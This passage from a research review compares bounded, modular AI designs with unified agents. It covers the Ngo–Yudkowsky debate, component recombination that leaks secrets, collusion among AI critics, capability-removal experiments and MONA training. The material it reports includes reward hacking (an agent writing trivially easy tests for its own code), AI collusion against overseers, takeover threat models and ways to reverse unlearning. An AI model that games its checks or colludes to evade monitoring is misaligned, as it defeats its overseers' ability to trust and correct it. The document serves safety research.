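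The city's developers could reject any plan that uses the planner as a resource. That would catch the recommendation about the gates, but it might miss a plan that needs expert revision every month, because such revision looks like ordinary caution. Someone would have to write a criterion for distinguishing reasonable maintenance from dependence on the planner.

The city can also reject Armstrong's conclusion, because it is only a recommendation. He worries that a tool with the wrong preferences might hide this part of the plan. A planner gains nothing by hiding it when developers score each plan on the value it would have if adopted, as Drexler suggests.

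Much of the argument depends on the claim about "almost any goal", which can be tested. The participants in the discussion agreed on little more than a toy case and did not settle how far it generalises. Researchers could give planners a few hundred realistic tasks and count how often the top-scoring plan expands the planner's own role. They could then add a criterion against such expansion and check whether plans still expand the role indirectly.

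### Jobs that do not come apart

Drexler's architecture depends on people being able to divide a job into parts. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought it would be hard to make powerful services safe one by one, or to combine weak ones into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

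Ngo's example was the article he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the idea while another wrote the essay. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Many complex jobs do not divide into parts that people can specify separately.
2. Many jobs also draw on the same underlying abilities, so a single system with those abilities is more efficient than a separate system for each job.
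3. Systems that learn their own internal divisions outperform systems whose divisions people have designed.
4. Unified systems will therefore outcompete collections of bounded services.

Ngo objects to requiring that people understand what each module does and what it passes on, though not to modules themselves, since the human brain also has lobes. He points to end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole job from input to output. By 2019, this approach was already outperforming systems built from hand-designed stages on fairly simple tasks.

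Even if the job could be divided among bounded services, something would still have to choose and combine them, which Ngo calls the overseer. To handle new tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, great skill at planning, and enough running time to carry out complex plans. The overseer would then have the breadth that developers had removed from the services. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about whether a system divided this way can compete.

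Drexler replies that a task can be bounded without being divided into small areas of knowledge. He again uses translation as an example. Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than the model for a single pair, and its results were "reasonably close" to those of the best single-pair models. Another Google design contained many small subnetworks, which specialized during training without anyone assigning them subjects. Drexler expects the boundaries between areas of expertise within a bounded task to be soft in this way, because developers will choose them for efficiency and not to restrict what any part can do.

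By the same reasoning, one broad system could write Ngo's entire article and then stop. The task would still be bounded, but the system would not be narrow, so the argument that it is safe because it lacks certain skills would no longer apply. Drexler also leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He warns that an autonomous corporation with similar knowledge could create enormous risks if it maximised profit without constraint.

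Ngo's premise about learned divisions is the easiest to test. Researchers can build one system whose parts are specified by people and another that learns its own parts, then give both the same task and computing power. The results may well vary by field, since a bracket's shape and stresses are easy to separate but the politics and logistics of a military plan may not be.

### When the search is the danger

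In September 2021, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent hours in an online chat discussing whether people could use advanced AI safely. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised under its former name, the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky made many points, including one about AI planners that never act, and asked readers not to present any one of them as his main argument.

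Ngo asked about a system that makes far better plans than any human and only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked where the safety was supposed to come from. If a superintelligent system designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email. As premises and conclusion:

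1. Some problems are so hard that solving them takes a powerful search through possible actions and their consequences.
2. Such a search finds whatever scores highly, and it has no built-in division between steps that people would welcome and steps that would harm them.
3. A harmful plan does its harm whoever carries it out.
4. The dangerous capability is therefore the search, and leaving the execution to people removes little of the danger.

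Yudkowsky suggested that his listeners think of a faulty time machine, to keep them from imagining a scheming mind. It emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no wishes, but a strong enough search can still find an output that kills the operators if that output would lead to more paperclips.

Ngo then proposed a planner that deals only with hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that ordinary training would produce one. A user could also describe the real world to it as its next hypothetical, so he called such a planner "only one line of outer shell command away" from the thing people fear. The designer who connects her bracket program to a milling machine similarly turns its output into physical action.

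Ngo's replies were mostly about training. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could do many reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. He expected that systems trained to answer questions would lack many traits an agent needs, because training would not reward them. A system trained on experiments lasting a few hours might lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky thought a short memory was a sensible precaution but not enough to make the problem safe. He recalled a network that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) and then worked on passages of about 4,000.

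Ngo also wondered whether training could lead a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that spending 1% on working out how to kill the operators would be lethal.

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on more when the tasks were less ambitious. Ngo pointed out that existing systems beat people at quite a few tasks without a search general enough to attempt a takeover, and Yudkowsky accepted this. In a follow-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo began by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

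How much the argument matters for bounded AI therefore depends on the job. Yudkowsky was thinking of a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He found it plausible that developers could build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent, and he would have changed his research direction at once if a proof alone could save the world. His argument has little force against an AI that designs brackets, more against one that does strategic planning, and most against one that automates safety research. He thought solving alignment would be more dangerous work for an AI than designing molecular machines, because alignment work requires writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

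Yudkowsky also compared building a narrow model to training a system to drive red cars very well but not blue ones. Leaving blue cars out of the training wouldn't be enough, because the two skills have too much in common. He accepted that such a system was possible in principle, but expected ordinary training to find the shared skill first. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also make the opposite mistake of lumping together those that happen to occur together in humans. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear.

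Researchers can test whether two skills are separable by training a model on one, withholding training on the other and checking whether the model learns it anyway. Whether a narrow model is possible depends largely on the results for pairs such as repairing software and sabotaging it.

MIRI's later position relies less on the nature of search and more on the effects of training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that as developers make AIs more effective, the AIs tend to become more driven and behave more like agents. Developers also build agents on purpose, because customers want them. The page cites several models that went beyond their assigned tasks. The claim about training is easier to check than the one about search, since researchers can compare a model before and after training on harder problems.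 But the examples all involve general-purpose models, so they don't show whether a narrow model would change in the same way as it got better at designing brackets.

### Parts that keep their contracts

The fifth argument, recombination, applies even if every component stays within its limits. Hyland and colleagues, who favour bounded components, express it in a formula. Let P₁ to Pₙ be the contracts of the components, and let G be the property that the whole system should have. Then, in general,

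P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

In words, all the contracts can hold while G fails. Take the three components that Hyland and colleagues keep apart, which handle private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Some invented contracts show how secrets could leak all the same. Suppose that G is "no outsider obtains the drawing of our new pump":

- The reader has the drawing. It answers questions that an order requires, giving at most two dimensions at a time.
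- The browser has no access to the drawing. It visits suppliers' websites and reports accurately what information they ask for.
- The sender has neither the drawing nor web access. It sends only messages that a checker has approved, and the checker blocks any message that contains a drawing.

A dishonest supplier's website requests two dimensions to quote a price. The browser reports the request, the reader supplies the numbers, and the checker sees no drawing and approves the message. The next day the website requests two more. If the drawing has 60 dimensions, the supplier has all of them after 30 messages. Every component has met its contract, but the contracts covered only single messages, while G covered all the messages together.

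The general argument has this form:

1. Several components have, between them, the abilities that some harm requires.
2. They must exchange information or pass work to one another, or they would be no use as a system.
3. Their contracts cover what each component does, but not every sequence of exchanges.
4. The system may therefore be able to do something that no component can do alone and no contract forbids.

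A limit of ten dimensions per supplier would stop this particular attack, unless two suppliers shared the dimensions they had received. Hyland and colleagues want mathematical results that show when local guarantees carry over to the whole system. Without such results, they write, modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". They answer the argument by pointing out that people can at least watch the exchanges within a divided system. In the pump example, the log contained 30 messages, whereas a single model with all three kinds of access might have sent the drawing in one.

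### General ability from many limited agents

Recombination might also produce general capability. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. By AGI they mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They think it might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is that general.

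Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents producing a financial report. Agent A takes on the job and delegates most of it. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and D runs code to analyse the trends. A then writes the summary. In their account, the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

This is an example, not an experiment, and the agents mostly pool affordances, such as B's ability to search and D's ability to run code. The same large language model could act as all four agents, in which case it would have had the breadth from the start. A network of narrow models that became general would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

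The agents in such a network need a way to find and call one another. Common protocols already provide one, and Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as the skills of individual agents. General ability could build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the component that assigns tasks. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents can buy skills from one another. People could also be part of the network, doing physical or specialised jobs while the agents set the objectives.

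Businesses often prefer a cheap specialised agent to an expensive frontier model. Tomašev and colleagues expect this preference to create large numbers of specialised agents, which could combine into a patchwork. The market as a whole can therefore become more general even while businesses favour narrow systems, which weakens the case that narrow systems will displace general ones.

A network of agents might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because there is no obvious moment when this happens and the network can't simply be tested like a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, how often new partnerships between agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents form with heavy traffic between them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the hypothesis and identifies the same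 gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system.

Drexler would not regard this as a failure. His model also gets general ability from many bounded services, which is why Tomašev and colleagues cite him as a forerunner, and he presents that as the safer way to get it. He denies that the whole system would behave like one agent with one goal. He compares it to the world economy, in which competition leads firms to protect themselves, gather resources and improve their technology without any central will. The comparison is a fair answer to the fear of a single hostile mind, but a weaker answer to the fear that nobody can steer or stop the whole system.

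### Whether the parts would collude

Components might also collude against the people who use them. Drexler considers such collusion fragile. He argues that it is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can succeed even if some defect. Designers can create the opposite conditions by using many different systems, giving some of them the job of criticising the others, telling each one only what its task requires, and running fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next. He adds that most of these choices are good engineering anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers.

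Differences between the critics strongly affect how often a deceptive plan gets through. Suppose that a plan gets through only if none of the ten critics reports it, and that each has a 50% chance of not reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the plan gets through about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If the critics are copies of one model and always respond alike, it gets through half the time.

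Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a real network may all run on the same base model. They count this as an advantage of AI systems over human organisations because it makes coordination easier. For Drexler, however, similarity between agents is one of the conditions that help them collude. His argument is therefore better read as advice to designers than as a prediction about networks that grow without a plan.

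It also covers only part of the problem, because the three components that revealed the pump drawing never colluded. Ten independent critics would have caught the leak only if one of them had been adding up the dimensions.

Researchers can test recombination on a small scale by building a system from components whose individual limits they have measured, then looking for tasks that only the combination can do. They can also plant a harmful task that needs several components, and vary the contracts and the similarity of the critics to see which changes prevent the system from completing it. A system that passed would still need retesting whenever somebody connected a new component.

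## Laboratory experiments on limiting what a model knows and can do

Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars depends on whether a network can learn one skill without also learning related ones. Some experimenters have tested this by trying to produce a model that has only the skill they want. Others train a broad model and try to leave out a particular skill or body of knowledge. Any method with this second aim is called capability removal.

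### A narrow skill that needed broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a task on which the obvious way to get a narrow model, training it only on examples of its job, fails.

The task uses parity, which is easy to work out by hand. Count the ones in a string of zeros and ones. If the count is odd, the parity is 1, and if it is even, the parity is 0. To find the parity of a long string, you can cut it into pieces, find the parity of each piece, and then take the parity of the results. Here are 16 bits in four pieces:

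| Piece | 1011 | 0110 | 1000 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The results, 1010, contain two ones, so the parity of the whole string is 0. Counting all ten ones directly gives the same answer.

This rule is very hard for a network to learn from examples. Flipping any one of the 16 bits flips the answer, so a network that has identified 15 of them still does no better than guessing and gets no signal that it is close. Michaud and colleagues also hid the relevant bits among 64, and added four control bits to each input to show which task to do. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to compute the parity of four particular bits out of the 64, without being told which four. In the composite task, all four control bits were on and the network had to compute the parity of all 16 relevant bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, and about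 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

They trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite task. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though every example they saw was composite, compared with one in five for the first group.

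The likely explanation is that the networks learn the simple tasks first and then reuse them. One layer computes the four small parities and the next combines them, which is only another four-bit parity, so the network never has to find all 16 bits at once. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have no second layer to do the combining, learned the composite task much more slowly, and only 19 of them succeeded. They still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so reuse by a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

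The broader training that helped consisted of four simple tasks that led up to the composite one. It included nothing as unrelated as Roman history or cookery, which general models also know about. If the same holds for real jobs, a model that designs brackets might need broad training in geometry and mechanics but no training in how people think.

Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. In many domains, developers already train good specialised models on data from that domain alone. Models for self-driving cars, for example, don't need to be trained on internet text first.

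### Cutting a general model down

Where broad training proves necessary, a developer could train a general model first and narrow it afterwards. Fine-tuning is the usual way to specialise a model, but it mostly adds a speciality to the model's existing abilities, and it can have side effects. Pruning goes further by deleting parts of the trained network.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether each skill has its own neurons, which would make pruning simple. They trained networks on two separate composite parity tasks and tried to keep only the first. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the network's loss (its error) on the first task, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. Then they trained the network briefly to repair the damage. Further training on the second task often brought back some of its performance, which showed that it had partly survived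 the pruning. How much the two tasks overlapped in the network varied with the random numbers used to start the training.

They got a cleaner result by training the network further on the first task before pruning, with a penalty on every neuron in use. The quantity to minimise was

L + λ(‖θ₁‖ + ‖θ₂‖ + …)

where L is the loss on the first task, ‖θ₁‖ is the overall size of the parameters attached to the first neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that does little for the first task adds more to the penalty than it saves in loss, so training shrinks all its parameters together. After this treatment, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the second task at any level of pruning.

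They then compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch as ways of making a small, specialised network. In the first comparison, the narrow task was to recognise even handwritten digits, and the starting model had two layers of 1,200 neurons. Each method had to reach 97% accuracy with as few neurons and training examples as possible. Pruning did best, and only pruning could reliably shrink the network below 25 neurons.

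The second comparison tested predicting Python code, using Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. Michaud and colleagues pruned the model by deleting parts of it, then trained it on Python to recover performance. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. The researchers describe this finding as tentative.

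After recovery training, models from which the researchers had deleted parts at random did about as well as models from which they had deleted the parts that seemed least useful for Python. So there may be no separate set of Python neurons to keep, or at least none that their scoring method could find. Pruning may help mostly because it starts with an already trained network.

A smaller model is also not necessarily narrower. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and language models on anything outside the chosen job, and they say that doing so would have made the paper more complete. It is therefore unclear how much knowledge of chemistry the pruned Llama model kept. Pruning also requires a general model to start from, so it might reduce the number of general models in use but would not remove the need to train them.

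### Leaving documents out

Capability removal starts from the unwanted ability. The most direct method is to filter the training data, so that the model never sees the relevant material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a harmless stand-in, a public set of questions about subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques. Their method had four steps:

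1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and listed its characteristic terms.
2. A program searched all the training documents for these terms. More than 90% contained too few of them to need a closer look and went straight into the training set.
3. The strict filter discarded all the rest. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in.
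4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

The original test of what the models knew offered four answers to each question, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but lower than the unfiltered model.

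The filtered models showed no apparent net loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But the strict filter removed about one document in twelve, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the models in ways that standard tests do not detect.

They also tried to mislead the models about the subject by adding documents with false information to the training data. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

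### Leaving words out

Unwanted material often appears in small pieces inside harmless documents. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English text, the model learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in it. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either keep such phrases or discard the text around them too.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a demanding test because the two subjects overlap so much. To label tokens, they applied a sparse autoencoder to an existing language model. This tool separates a network's internal activity into more interpretable features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule catches a whole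 phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just its last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the full training set.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the classifier's labels. They either left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

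They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown, which measures how much less computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. The slowdown was greater for larger models. At the largest size, an ordinary model would need about 1/30 of the computing to match a model trained on filtered documents, and less than 1/7,000 to match one trained with tokens replaced. Predictions improve slowly as computing increases, so this does not mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine.

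The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about common health problems, one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering only slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others, to test whether a model that knows no medicine can still recognise a medical question. The models trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models could separate medicine from everything else but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so filtering also limits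 how finely a developer can set the rules.

The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A more aggressive filter can compensate, but it also weakens the model in other subjects. The systems that supplied Rathi and Radford's labels were also far more capable than the models they were training, an advantage that developers of the strongest models will not have.

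### Keeping a subject in removable parts

Another approach, gradient routing, trains a model on all the data and confines what it learns about the unwanted subject to a part of the network that developers can later delete. Training computes a small correction, called a gradient, for each parameter after each batch of examples. Ordinary training applies these corrections throughout the network, but gradient routing applies the corrections from examples about the unwanted subject only to the chosen part.

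Alex Cloud and others introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Then they deleted those units and retrained the model on some virology. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on text about biological threats, but only 0.032 higher on general text. The loss on the threat-related text stayed higher even when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted units had held knowledge of the subject beyond those words.

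Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved a small part of every layer and treated the articles in three ways:

- When the label said biology, only the reserved part learned from the article.
- When an article was reliably about something else, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
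- Most articles carried no reliable label, and the whole network learned from those.

At the end they set the reserved part to zero.

Unlabelled biology may end up in the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in a simpler experiment, trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.007. With document filtering it is 1 by definition, since a model learns normally from anything the filter misses.

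The leakage was so low because the effect reinforces itself. Once labelled examples have made the reserved part good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

In the Wikipedia experiment, gradient masking left a 254-million-parameter model with less knowledge of biology than strict filtering did, even though the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model kept more knowledge of those related subjects than the strictly filtered one. However, it learned everything else more slowly, and needed about 5% or 6% more computing to match an ordinary model's general knowledge.

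A newer experiment applies the idea to several subjects at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Anyone running the model can switch each module on or off, so one training run provides 16 combinations. Data filtering needs a separate model for each combination, and it took five times as much computing to train the five versions that the researchers compared directly.

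Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure how much a model has lost. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model that has completed 60% of its training. The ratio doesn't fall to zero, because a general grasp of language helps with any text. With complete labels, their 800-million-parameter model closely matched data filtering in what it kept and what it lost. With labels for only half the data, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed subjects more effectively as the models grew.

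For red-team testing, a company could give authorised testers a version with the cybersecurity module and everyone else a version without it. But the cybersecurity module in this experiment learned from research papers, while the shared core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Much of the skill of finding faults in a program probably comes from understanding programs, and that understanding would remain in the core. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible, by any method, when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

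### Training the ability back in

A model can fail every test of a subject and still have most of what it needs to do well. One way to check is to retrain it on the missing subject and measure how much text it needs to relearn it. The amount matters because any model will relearn a subject such as biology if given enough text about it.

Researchers usually compare their results with unlearning, which alters a finished model until it performs badly on the chosen subject. The three teams that retrained both their own model and an unlearned one all found the unlearning easier to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method similar to unlearning that scrambles the internal activity that text on the subject would normally produce.

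| Experiment | Subject | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Knowledge related to biological weapons | Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with circuit breaking |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Reversing unlearning took the least text; document filtering took 1.5 times as much, and replacing tokens 13 times as much |
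| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 50 steps reversed unlearning; gradient masking and strict filtering both took 350 |
| Roland and colleagues | Four specialised subjects | About 0.5 million tokens mostly reversed unlearning; removal by modules held up about as well as filtering |

The rows are not comparable because the models, subjects and amounts of retraining all differ. Roland and colleagues say their small amount of retraining represents a limited attacker.

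O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that 10,000 steps is many in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone equipped to run 100 steps could easily run more. They suggest that attackers may find good text harder to get than computing power. The public collection of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make and was designed to be fairly harmless.

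A company might fine-tune a model on its own reports with no hostile intent. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models gained none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A fresh network that had been trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitators had produced matching outputs,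 but the originally bilingual one still had Korean in its parameters. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with arithmetic when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

These results led to a two-step method. The first step is unlearning, which makes the model behave as if it lacked the skill. The second is distilling that model into a fresh network, which learns its behaviour but not the hidden skill. Adding distillation made all three unlearning methods tested harder to reverse, in some cases almost as hard as data filtering.

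The initial unlearning still has to work well. In the arithmetic experiment, the model treated with the best unlearning method scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. With the worst method, it scored 62% and 6.8%, and the network distilled from it was less resistant to retraining.

Distilling into a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version. They damaged the unlearned network and then repaired it by distillation:

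θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and N for random noise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α gives more resistance to retraining but makes the repair take more computing. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of perfect data filtering using 60% to 80% of the computing, and needed labels for 0.01% of the training data.

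These results weaken the case for building narrow models by pruning. In the pruning experiments, pruning was the more efficient way to get a small model that was good at Python. But a pruned network keeps many of its old parameters, and the Korean experiment is a reason to worry about what else they contain. If narrowness is supposed to provide safety, distillation may be worth using even though it is less efficient. To settle this, someone would have to prune and distil the same model and compare how quickly each version relearned an unwanted skill.

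### Supplying the information in the prompt

Retraining requires access to the model's parameters. A user without that access can still paste a textbook page into the prompt, and a model connected to the web can find the page itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which made the answer obvious even to a non-expert. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They had not learned the facts in training, but they could use them once someone supplied them.

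Circuit breaking gave more protection here because it interfered with the model's handling of the subject even when the model was given the answer. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

Looking up an answer in an abstract is much easier than carrying out a laboratory project from a manual, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt can replace years of specialised reading. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right passage already has much of the information, which limits how much the model helps.

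There is less evidence on the other methods. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have the same weakness but did not test it. Rathi and Radford did not test it either, though they suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn a removed ability from a few examples found with a search tool. Roland and colleagues and Lee and colleagues looked for hidden ability by retraining their models, so their tests don't show what the models would do with a good explanation in the prompt.

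Removing knowledge from the model in a bounded system is therefore useful only if the system is also limited in what it can read. A model with no knowledge of virology and no network access cannot look the subject up. If another component can browse the web and pass on what it finds, the system regains that knowledge. Supplying knowledge from outside the model can also be useful when people control it, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a specialised database for trusted users only.

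### Topics and general skills

None of the capability-removal experiments produced a narrow model, and none was meant to. A language model whose medical knowledge has been removed can still discuss law, write programs and plan a holiday. To make it narrow this way, developers would have to identify and remove every other subject outside its intended use.

They would also have to deal with abilities, such as planning, that are not subjects. Filtering works on virology because virology has its own vocabulary and journals, which planning lacks. Repair manuals, commentaries on chess games, recipes and most novels all show somebody working out steps towards a goal. A filter strict enough to remove planning from the training data would leave very little, and a model trained on the remainder would probably be bad at designing brackets.

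There is some evidence that filtering works less well outside factual knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes left models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Comparing those attempts with their own results, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but cannot prevent general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would find any text that makes a model better at medicine, some of which may not mention medicine.

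The arithmetic experiment of Lee and colleagues comes closest to removing a general skill, because multiplication is a procedure rather than a set of facts about the world. But multiplication is also easy to label, and a model can rebuild it from the skills it kept. Anyone who can add and follow instructions can work out 6 × 4 as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6. The small networks in the experiment may not have been able to do this, but a strong reasoning model certainly could. The parity experiment also suggests that a removed skill may soon return if the model keeps all of its component skills, since networks that had the simple skills learned the composite one far more easily.

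Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, or whether its intelligence comes mostly from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. If the mechanisms are separate, it should be possible to move a few of them into a narrow model that does its job just as well. A narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to build if most of the intelligence comes from a single algorithm. Their result with random pruning doesn't settle the question, because separate mechanisms could still be spread across the same neurons.

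Developers may not need to remove a model's ability to plan if they can remove the facts that a dangerous plan would depend on. Rathi and Radford propose filtering out text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, including the traps they set to catch misbehaviour. Rathi and Radford expect their results to carry over to this kind of text, but they have not tested this. A capable planner with web access could also look up the traps.

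## Laboratory experiments on limiting tasks, planning horizon and budget

A developer who can't remove a model's ability to plan can still choose what to reward it for during training, limit how long it runs, or train it further on a single task. Experimenters have tested all three measures on general-purpose models.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want. Suppose a design agent chooses the load tests for a bracket and then designs the bracket. It can get a perfect score by choosing tests that even a flimsy bracket would pass. This is a multi-step hack because choosing easy tests earns no extra reward until the agent exploits them, and a flimsy bracket would fail proper tests.

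Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose a training method that removes the reward for such schemes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward for that step and for all later ones. At step *i* it favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action with the highest value of

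rᵢ + aᵢ

The new term, aᵢ, is an overseer's approval of that one action. The overseer may be a person or another model, and judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the job without seeing the action's results.

An agent trained this way can still do long jobs, because the overseer can approve a step whose benefit comes much later. But if the overseer can't see why the step is useful, the agent gets no extra reward for it.

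### The agent that wrote its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried a programming version of the bracket problem with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google. They trained it on 649 Python problems and evaluated it on 500. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, less a small penalty for length.

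Both training methods used the same scores, and test-writing counted for a tenth as much as the program. Some invented scores for the program show the difference, leaving out the length penalty and discounting:

| Tests the model writes | Score for tests | Score for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
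| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them.

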